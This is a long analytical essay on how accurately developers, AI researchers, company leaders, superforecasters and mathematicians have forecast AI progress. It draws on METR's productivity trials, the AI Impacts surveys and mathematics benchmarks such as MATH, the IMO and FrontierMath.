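The outside experts may have relied on two earlier experiments, which found that AI made programmers 21 and 56 percent faster. Their forecasts fall between those figures. But both experiments used artificial tasks. In the one with the larger effect, programmers wrote a very basic web server, which AI could do well because its training data probably contained many similar programs. The developers in the later study worked instead on old projects with a million lines of code, which they already knew extremely well.

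Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that the AI lacked information about the project that nobody had written down.

The developers were better at judging which tasks would take longer than at judging the effect of AI. Their estimates of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition offer an explanation. Developers soon find out whether a task took as long as they predicted, but they never find out whether AI saved as much time as they expected, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. This may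 be why they still believed, after the study, that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

### The 2026 follow-up

The trial tested tools from early 2025 on one kind of work, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to smaller or unfamiliar projects, or to later models. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the experiment's design. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why.

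Taken at face value, the new results show that the returning developers spent 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers spent 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long the tasks took.

But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had left out some tasks because a coin toss might force them to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI. Another finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

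Leaving out tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't affect the other six. All ten would take 20 hours without AI and 16 with it, a saving of 20 percent. If the developer leaves out three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, and the measured saving falls to 7 percent.

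METR (2026) therefore says that the true saving was probably larger than measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Some developers also worked on other things while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say exactly how long a task had taken. The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to 2026 tools, but the follow-up doesn't provide a reliable figure to replace it.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided asking anyone to work without AI. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't leave out the tasks that suited AI best, but the pilot doesn't show how working with either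 model compares with working without AI.

### Faster work and finished work

Without good experiments, people often ask users instead. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and two times, depending on the wording of the question. The answers can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may not matter much to the project.

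METR doubts that even the figures for value are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also checked the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Similar doubts apply to people who build AI. In October 2026, in informal polls at the AI company Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had studied the company's internal data, considered these answers very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and plausibly between 1.3 and three times as fast. The staff were estimating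 their own speed, not the company's, and a forecaster who confused the two would be wrong by a large factor.

Part of the difference comes from work that AI doesn't speed up. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. After the companies introduced AI coding agents, the amount of code grew by 30 percent, but their rate of completing planned tasks and features did not change significantly, UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports. Another developer usually has to review new code before it goes into the product. The average review time rose from about seven days to ten and a half, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. A company leader's forecast of how much code AI will write therefore doesn't show how much software a company will finish.

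### Practitioners in the two cases

Radiologists were more accurate than Hinton about jobs. In METR's trial, every group expected AI to save developers time, but it slowed them down. The developers' forecast was about 14 percentage points closer to the measured result than the outside experts' forecasts, which is some evidence that practitioners know more about their own work. Still, anyone who followed the developers' advice would have lost time.

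The radiologists had an easier question to answer. They could predict whether hospitals would still need them from what they saw every week, such as the questions other doctors asked them and the growing number of scans. The developers had to predict how much time AI would save, which required a comparison they never saw in their daily work.

Self-interest also played a different role in the two forecasts. The radiologists' forecast suited them, so we can't tell how much of its success came from knowledge. The developers exaggerated the benefits of a tool that might one day compete with them, though they had no obvious reason to. Anyone who raised the developers' forecast of the saving, assuming that practitioners always play down machines, would have been even further from the result.

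METR suggests that AI companies survey managers or people who study productivity, instead of asking individual workers about themselves. METR expects, but has not shown, that managers may be better able to compare results across a team. A trial like the one in 2025 could test this by also asking the developers' managers for a forecast.

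## AI researchers and company leaders on their own field

If researchers and builders are the right people to ask, they should do best on questions about AI itself. Since 2016, AI researchers have answered nearly the same questions in four large surveys, and some of their early forecasts can now be checked. The heads of AI companies have also made public forecasts with specific dates.

### How the surveys work

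AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, and again for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it invited researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation describes the topic only vaguely, so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also pays respondents about $50 each to encourage people who are less interested in the subject to take part.

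AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short. In 2023 each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. Respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Researchers outside those laboratories can only guess what the laboratories could build.

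Half the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The other half are given fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability for each. Grace and colleagues then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every future year, and average the curves. The group's date is the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. If three people's curves give probabilities of 90, 40 and 5 percent for 2040, the average is 45 percent, so the group's date falls after 2040.

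The curve they use, a gamma distribution, always approaches 100 percent. It can therefore represent someone who thinks a machine will never do a task only as someone who expects it in the very distant future.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to survey answers and averaging those curves both require judgement. For example, the 2016 survey has produced two dates for machines that can do everything, 2056 and 2061. The first matches the median answer of 40 years to one version of the question, and the second comes from the averaged curves.

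### Four surveys

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the date by which respondents gave this a 50 percent chance of happening.

| Survey | Authors invited from | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 venues | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 venues | 2060 |
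| 2023 | 6 venues | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 venues | 2042 |

AI Impacts first published the date from its 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it slightly after cleaning the data. The number of respondents rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It published the results in September 2026, when the forecasts were 21 months old.

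All three revisions have moved the date earlier. Forecasters who use evidence well should revise in each direction about equally often, so this suggests that respondents have been slow to recognise how fast AI was improving. But three revisions are not many, and the first moved the date by only a year.

The date by which respondents expected machines to master all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The forecast for all tasks therefore seems to have been closer to a general impression, which a year of striking news could change, than to a conclusion drawn from forecasts for particular tasks.

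The respondents also differ from the field as a whole. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, and were less likely to reply, so the surveys would probably have given a somewhat earlier date if everyone had replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about AI researchers in general than about the people who build the systems.

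### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the forecasts for 32 narrower tasks six and a half years after the survey. Because a task counted as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, he used respondents' predictions for the first five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that AI had done ten.

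He calculated a Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 baseline. He then tested whether respondents had been too cautious or too hopeful overall by multiplying or dividing every waiting time by 1.5. Either change worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

Two days later Levermore changed his mind about two tasks, and his revised version gives a score of 0.21, or 0.26 with later dates and 0.29 with earlier ones. One task was winning at the video game StarCraft, which didn't affect the score because he had counted the forecast as 50 percent, and that scores 0.25 whatever happens. The other was a program explaining its own play in a game. He had counted that forecast as 10 percent, so its score rose from (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. This one debatable verdict raised the average across 32 tasks by 0.025, which is the whole difference between the two published scores.

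Even 0.21 is less impressive than it looks. Someone who gave each of the 32 tasks a 30 percent chance would have scored

(10 × 0.7² + 22 × 0.3²) / 32 ≈ 0.215,

which is almost the same. Respondents were good at predicting how many tasks AI would master, but their forecasts of which ones were only slightly more useful than giving the same answer every time. Levermore is more favourable to them. When he randomly reassigned the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so respondents did know something about the order. But a random order is easier to beat than a uniform answer, and he tried only one.

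His method also penalises respondents slightly, because he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest of the three probabilities, so a task with a 10 percent chance after five years and a 50 percent chance after ten counted as 10 percent. He warned that laboratories may have succeeded at some tasks without announcing it, and that his verdicts were partly subjective. He was 90 percent sure that the true number of successes was between seven and 15. He was also unsure whether accuracy over a few years is much evidence of accuracy over decades.

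The individual results show where respondents went wrong:

| Task | 50 percent date, from the 2016 survey | Done by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | yes |
| Win at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | no |
| Win at StarCraft | 2021 | no |
| Fold laundry as well as people | about 2022 | no |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2023 | no |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | yes |
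| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | yes |

AI managed several tasks involving language or code at least three years earlier than the researchers predicted, but was later than predicted at some games and at handling objects. The group predicted the total well, but someone who relied on that success could still have been badly wrong about a particular profession.

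Nobody seems to have rescored the whole list, but a few later results are known. Levermore thought that GPT-4, launched shortly after his first version, could write the high-school essay, which would make that forecast about right. The forecast for Python code got slightly worse between 2016 and 2022, despite six more years of evidence. The 2022 respondents put it at around 2027, a year later than the 2016 group had, and in 2023 respondents moved it to 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023 and definitely could by 2024.

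The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. In December 2024, respondents expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054, but it seems to have done so in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

Scoring the forecasts again would be much more informative than the first scoring, because the forecast year for a 50 percent chance of success was 2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 tasks.

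### Tasks or occupations

The 2023 respondents expected the automation of all occupations to come 69 years after the automation of all tasks. A gap also appeared in the other surveys. In December 2024 it was still 56 years, with all occupations expected to be automated by 2098.

Slow adoption by employers can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction, given in both questions, to "think feasibility, not adoption". Other respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

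Earlier questions may also have affected the answers about full automation. The occupations version first asked people when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking in detail about a surgeon's work could make full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question asked respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, so those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Grace and colleagues do not know which explanation is right.

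Asking for probabilities instead of dates has a smaller effect. In 2023, respondents who named the years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence at roughly 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at roughly 2057. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight, which produces the published date of 2047.

The effect varies by question. Levermore compared the two versions for ten of the narrower tasks in the 2016 survey and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and the same for three. Subtracting a fixed number of years therefore would not correct for the wording.

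Respondents were randomly assigned to different versions of the questions, so the wording and order must have caused most of these differences. If such details can move the answer by 17 or 69 years, the respondents cannot have had firm beliefs about the date. A ministry that planned for 2042 based on the researchers' answers would be relying heavily on AI Impacts' choice of the word "tasks". Changes between surveys are more reliable than any single date, since the wording has stayed almost the same.

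Most respondents did not seem to realise how much they disagreed. In 2023 only 10 percent thought their view of the timing differed a lot from the typical researcher's, although individual forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries.

### Researchers on the automation of research

AI researchers asked whether AI can do AI research are practitioners judging their own field, like radiologists asked about radiology. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and a 10 percent chance by 2043. Respondents were less willing to answer this question than any other, and about 10 percent of those who saw it skipped it.

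Respondents most often named "computer and mathematical" occupations (91 times, compared with 56 for healthcare) when asked which existing occupation would be among the last for machines to take over. They had just been asked about AI researchers, which may have brought such jobs to mind.

The researchers gave much earlier dates for tasks than for their own occupation. They gave AI a 50 percent chance of replicating a high-quality machine learning paper within 12 years, and of researching and writing one within 19, or by about 2042. A researcher's job involves more than papers, but that seems unlikely to explain why they gave the job only a 10 percent chance of being automatable by about the same date. Much of their caution about their own profession may therefore be another effect of asking about occupations rather than tasks.

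Surveyed AI researchers expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, two years before it could write a good paper in their own field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues for nearly the opposite order, in which AI research may be automatable before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also have detailed data on how their own staff work, and a strong competitive reason to use it.

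So far the evidence points to an earlier date than the respondents gave. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90 percent of its research and development work, which is level three on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy). But the estimate is self-reported, and people could still have a large role in that work. GPT-6 also still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

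None of this shows that the 5 percent forecast was wrong, since 2033 is seven years away. The researchers may turn out to be right for the same reason as the radiologists, whose jobs included much that image-reading software could not do. AI research involves choosing which experiments are worth doing as well as running them. But patients, procedures and the law also kept radiologists in work, and an AI company faces fewer such obstacles to automating its own laboratory.

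### Forecasts by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website with unnamed graders, marks forecasts for 2025 by three heads of AI companies as missed. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its results are a poor guide to how often company leaders are wrong. Evidence from 2026 also makes some of the misses look smaller.

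Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025. As of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. If the forecast was about Anthropic, it came true less than a year late, or possibly sooner, since the company may have passed 90 percent before November. If it was about programmers everywhere, Anthropic's figure isn't enough to judge it, because an AI company is likely to use AI more than most employers do. The figure is also Anthropic's own, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work, as the study of more than 700 companies showed.

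Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would join the workforce in 2025. By OpenAI's own figures, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026. Agents are clearly part of the work there, but a day of agent effort may achieve much less than a day of human work, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on employment or GDP. "Join the workforce" is so vague that graders could still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

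Elon Musk, who heads xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This was the boldest of the three predictions and has proved the least accurate. Todd thinks AI is arguably already better than people at solving mathematical problems, but GPT-6's failures at debugging show that experienced researchers were still better than AI at some intellectual work in 2026.

A fourth forecast can't be judged yet. According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were saying in January 2025 that AGI would arrive in two to five years (2027 to 2030). They had no agreed definition of AGI, so people may still disagree after 2030 about whether they were right.

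Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by multiplying the predicted time by one to three. He found that over the previous 18 months, events they had predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. If the same correction applied to the forecast of AGI in two to five years, the range would become two to 15 years and end in 2040, only two years before the surveyed researchers' latest date for machines that can do every task. But Todd's rule comes from a short period of fast progress, and nobody has tested it on forecasts of several years. He also took part in the debate he is judging, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

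### Closeness or a commercial motive

In recent years, published researchers have mostly predicted AI advances too late, while company leaders have predicted them somewhat too early. The leaders may expect earlier dates because they know more, or because they are promoting their products. A listener should trust their forecasts in the first case and discount them in the second.

The correction Todd found is small enough to suggest that company leaders are not only advertising and know something useful about the next year or two. But better information alone would not explain why they err mainly in one direction. A commercial motive would, and so would optimism about their own projects.

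Ordinary employees help to separate the two explanations a little, because raising money is not usually their job. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults:

| Belief | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
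| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of my current work by 2030 | over half | 5% (workers) |
| With AI, a task that suits it takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |

The last row suggests that the staff expect more partly because they already get more out of AI. They may have better tools, more practice or work that suits AI more. But they were reporting their own impressions, and the informal polls at Anthropic gave estimates far above METR's figure for the company's actual progress. People who work with AI all day can therefore overestimate it without meaning to mislead.

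The staff's forecasts about their own jobs also contrast with those of the surveyed researchers, who thought their profession would be among the hardest to automate. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers answered in 2023, before three more years of progress, and not all Anthropic staff are researchers. Still, the staff's forecasts are evidence that practitioners don't always think they are irreplaceable.

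Some of the difference probably existed before anyone joined a company. Sarma and colleagues warn that even surveys of researchers may attract people optimistic about their field. This selection is probably stronger at a company trying to build AGI. In Armstrong and Sotala's corrected data on older predictions, researchers working on general AI also gave fewer very distant dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed.

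To find out, a study could ask company staff and outside researchers the same short-range questions in private and pay both groups for accuracy, as METR did with its economists and machine-learning experts. If the staff gave later dates in private than in public, that would be evidence of a commercial motive. If their dates stayed the same and proved more accurate than the outsiders', their closeness to the work would be the better explanation.

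## Mathematics: forecasts from 2021 to 2026

Superforecasters, AI researchers, company heads and mathematicians have all predicted how soon AI would solve hard mathematics problems, and AI has since passed several of the milestones they were asked about. Most of the outcomes are easy to judge because a numerical answer is either right or wrong, but other mathematicians may need years to check a long new proof.

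### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a set of problems from competitions for top US high-school mathematicians. When researchers released it in January 2021, the best model solved about 7 percent of the problems, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, while the computer science undergraduates who tried them scored between 40 and 90 percent. The researchers noticed that bigger models did only slightly better. If that continued, they wrote, substantial progress would require better algorithms.

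In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley whose group had created the dataset, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score on the dataset as of 30 June in each of the next four years. For 2022 they predicted 12.7 percent and thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The actual best score was 50.3 percent, and they had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025.

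Google published the 50.3 percent result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score on the due date would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But their forecast of when AI would pass 50 percent would still have been off by about three years.

Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, the team of superforecasters with a particular interest in AI. They thought there was roughly a three in four chance that AI would still score below 50.3 percent in 2026.

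Nobody seems to have recorded AI researchers' forecasts in 2021. The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MATH had struck Steinhardt as bold, and he generally expects faster progress than his colleagues do, so he thinks most AI researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. This is weak evidence, and Steinhardt says only that the researchers were "probably" more wrong.

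The next year Steinhardt registered his own forecast. The best score on the MATH dataset in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had expected slightly too much. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that most of the possible sources of improvement he had listed had materialised, but that he had forgotten newer models would also train on more data. The median forecast for the same date on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was also too high, at 76.3 percent.

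In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts predicted the score for 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the eventual outcome a probability of 9.3 percent and the experts 21.4 percent. The experts' relative success made Steinhardt reconsider his low opinion of his colleagues, which he had based on hallway conversations. In the tournament, experts had to give numbers and could earn a small reward for accuracy. They may forecast better when they have to write down a probability.

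### A gold medal at the Olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), high-school students from around the world attempt six problems in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been at the 2008 Olympiad, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had lost money betting on Lee Sedol, discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano published both their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The 2022 tournament included a question about the same milestone.

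| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. The model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Google announced a similar result. Both models solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold.

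All four forecasts scored far worse than the 0.25 baseline. Christiano reckoned that someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as him, because Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Some readers objected that a factor of two was too much for one question that both men had considered for only a few hours, and Christiano largely agreed.

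The best analysis came from a reader who had won a silver medal at the 2016 Olympiad and later sat on the jury of a comparable contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics. Christiano had given AI an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal and a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. The juror thought the ratio should be much higher than two to one, because a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem. The juror also thought that existing algebraic methods could probably handle most of the geometry, and that a program had a better than even chance of solving the easier combinatorics problems by 2024. On a set like the one from 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points by solving five problems worth seven points each, without being remotely able to solve the sixth.

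The two companies' models scored exactly that in 2025. The juror had expected a program with dedicated solvers for different types of problem, but OpenAI said it had not used a narrow, task-specific method. The juror also gave no overall probability of a gold, so the comment can't go in the table. But it shows how a practitioner's knowledge can improve a forecast, here by showing that the target was easier than its name suggested.

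A play-money market on the question stood at 58 percent soon after it opened in 2022. Someone who thought that was far too high then bet it down to 40. Both prices were closer to the outcome than any forecast in the table, but so few people had traded by then that the prices may reflect only a handful of opinions.

Luck also played a part. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If the set had included two very hard problems, the same models might both have missed gold, and the forecasters would have looked much more accurate.

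### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath*, a benchmark meant to last longer than earlier ones. It contains hundreds of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). A computer can check every answer, and a model has less than a 1 percent chance of guessing one correctly. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2 percent of the problems.

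They also published comments from two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who had looked at some of the hardest problems. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term only a real expert in the area, or someone like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software, could solve them. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw and thought they were on a different level from Olympiad problems. Neither gave a date in the announcement.

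In 2025 a panel of 339 experts, most of whom were not mathematicians, forecast the best score by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 75 percent from the experts and 50 percent from members of the public. Of the experts, 23 percent expected a score of 90 percent or more by then. Todd, who joined the panel that August, forecast 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most.

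AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, according to Todd. It therefore passed the experts' figure for 2030 more than three years early. The experts' forecast was closer than the public's, but both were much too low.

The scores from the two years may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 338 problems in the new version, including a separate set of 43 exceptionally difficult ones. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the answer key is wrong, so fixing the key can raise an unchanged model's score. At the launch, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Errors on that scale could account for only a few points of the rise from 40 to 94 percent, and even a much higher error rate would be unlikely to explain all of it.

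OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and can see many of the problems and solutions, so a high score from an OpenAI model is more convincing if the model also does well on problems the company has never seen.

### Why a low score can rise fast

Todd attributes part of his error to how he read low scores. He now thinks that if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, because the score doubles both times. He had treated the step from 2 to 4 as more like going from 10 to 12.

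A score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100 percent, but the odds can. The odds are the number of problems a model solves divided by the number it fails, so a score of 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98. The table shows how that score rises if the odds double at regular intervals.

| Doublings of the odds | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
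| 6 | 57% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 9 | 91% |

Someone who saw the first three scores and added four points for each later interval would predict a final score of 36 percent instead of 91. The rise is fastest in the middle and slows near the top, where few unsolved problems remain.

FrontierMath followed this pattern fairly closely. Its score rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 40 percent at the end of 2025, which is five doublings in about 14 months, or one every little under three months. At that rate it would have reached 91 percent in late November 2026, and it was already at 94 percent in September. A forecaster could have done this calculation at the end of 2025 and come very close. In mid-2025, when the panel first answered, the trend was much shorter and so less reliable.

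Scores rose this quickly partly because a hard problem has many steps and a model must get nearly all of them right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and each is equally likely to go wrong. A model that gets 82 percent of steps right will solve 0.82²⁰, or about 2 percent, of such problems. At 90 percent it will solve 12 percent, at 95 percent 36 percent, and at 99 percent 82 percent. Improving its reliability at each step by 17 percentage points, from 82 to 99 percent, therefore raises its score by 80 points.

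A model may also be able to solve many problems that it usually fails. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that no model had scored above 29 percent in a single run, but that models had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once. A forecaster who knew only the first figure would have underestimated how much models could improve by becoming more consistent.

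A reader commenting on Steinhardt's first review thought that the forecasters should have given even a score of 80 percent on MATH more than a 5 percent chance, but acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight. The reader pointed out that researchers had tried few methods on MATH when the forecasters made their predictions, and that scores on a language test called LAMBADA had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of its release.

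But forecasters can't tell from a low score when the rise will begin. The best score on MATH stayed at about 7 percent for almost a year and a half before jumping to 50 percent. A forecaster who knew all this in 2021 should have given a much wider range, but would still have had trouble naming the year.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven unsolved problems as the most important in mathematics and offered a prize for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Another is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have solutions that remain smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved this problem.

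According to Todd, nobody had formally validated the result as of late October, and he thought validation could take several years. All the errors below therefore depend on a claim that may be wrong. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, but this too was OpenAI's claim.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | December 2024 | 50 percent chance by about 2054 |
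| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | early 2025 | perhaps a year and a half |
| Metaculus users | after October 2024 | median of December 2035 |
| Experts on the 2025 panel | 2025 | 20.4 percent by 2030, 60 percent by 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | 2025 | 20.5 percent by 2030 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2025 | 2 percent by 2027, 40 percent by 2030, 80 percent by 2040 |

If the proof is correct, the surveyed researchers' forecast was about 28 years too late. Hassabis came closest, with a date a few months before OpenAI announced its result, but he was talking about his own company's work. The Metaculus forecast came from only 17 people. Its question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires a mathematics journal to publish the proof and AI to work independently, so an AI that worked closely with mathematicians wouldn't count.

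The panel's question was easier in one respect, because AI only had to assist substantially, but it had a strict rule about when a problem counts as solved. As Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Clay Institute must accept the solution, which it does only if at least two years have passed since a suitable outlet published it and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. His forecast for 2027 was therefore close to zero, whatever AI might achieve.

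A proof announced in September 2026 can't satisfy the rule until late 2028 at the earliest. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to official recognition, and a similar delay would put recognition of a Navier–Stokes proof in about 2033. The panel's 20 percent forecast for 2030 could then get a good Brier score even though most members were wrong about what AI could do. Todd thinks his forecast of 7 percent by December 2027 was "woefully off", but if he was answering the panel's question, he will almost certainly score well on it.

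Mayland's 40 percent for 2030 was about twice the other superforecasters' median. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, and Mayland spent much of his effort deciding how seriously to take it. Hassabis made the statement in an interview, so any outsider who found it and believed it could use a company head's inside information, but Mayland suspected that some of the other superforecasters had never seen it.

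Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, called it "pure fantasy".

### What the mathematicians were judging

Few mathematicians gave forecasts that anyone can score. Tao and Gowers were mainly judging how hard the FrontierMath problems were for people, and there is no reason to think they were wrong. Like the Go professionals, they could tell how difficult the task was but not how fast the machines were improving. Gowers had been following AI less closely than its builders. When he saw AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that came close to a gold medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, he said it was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

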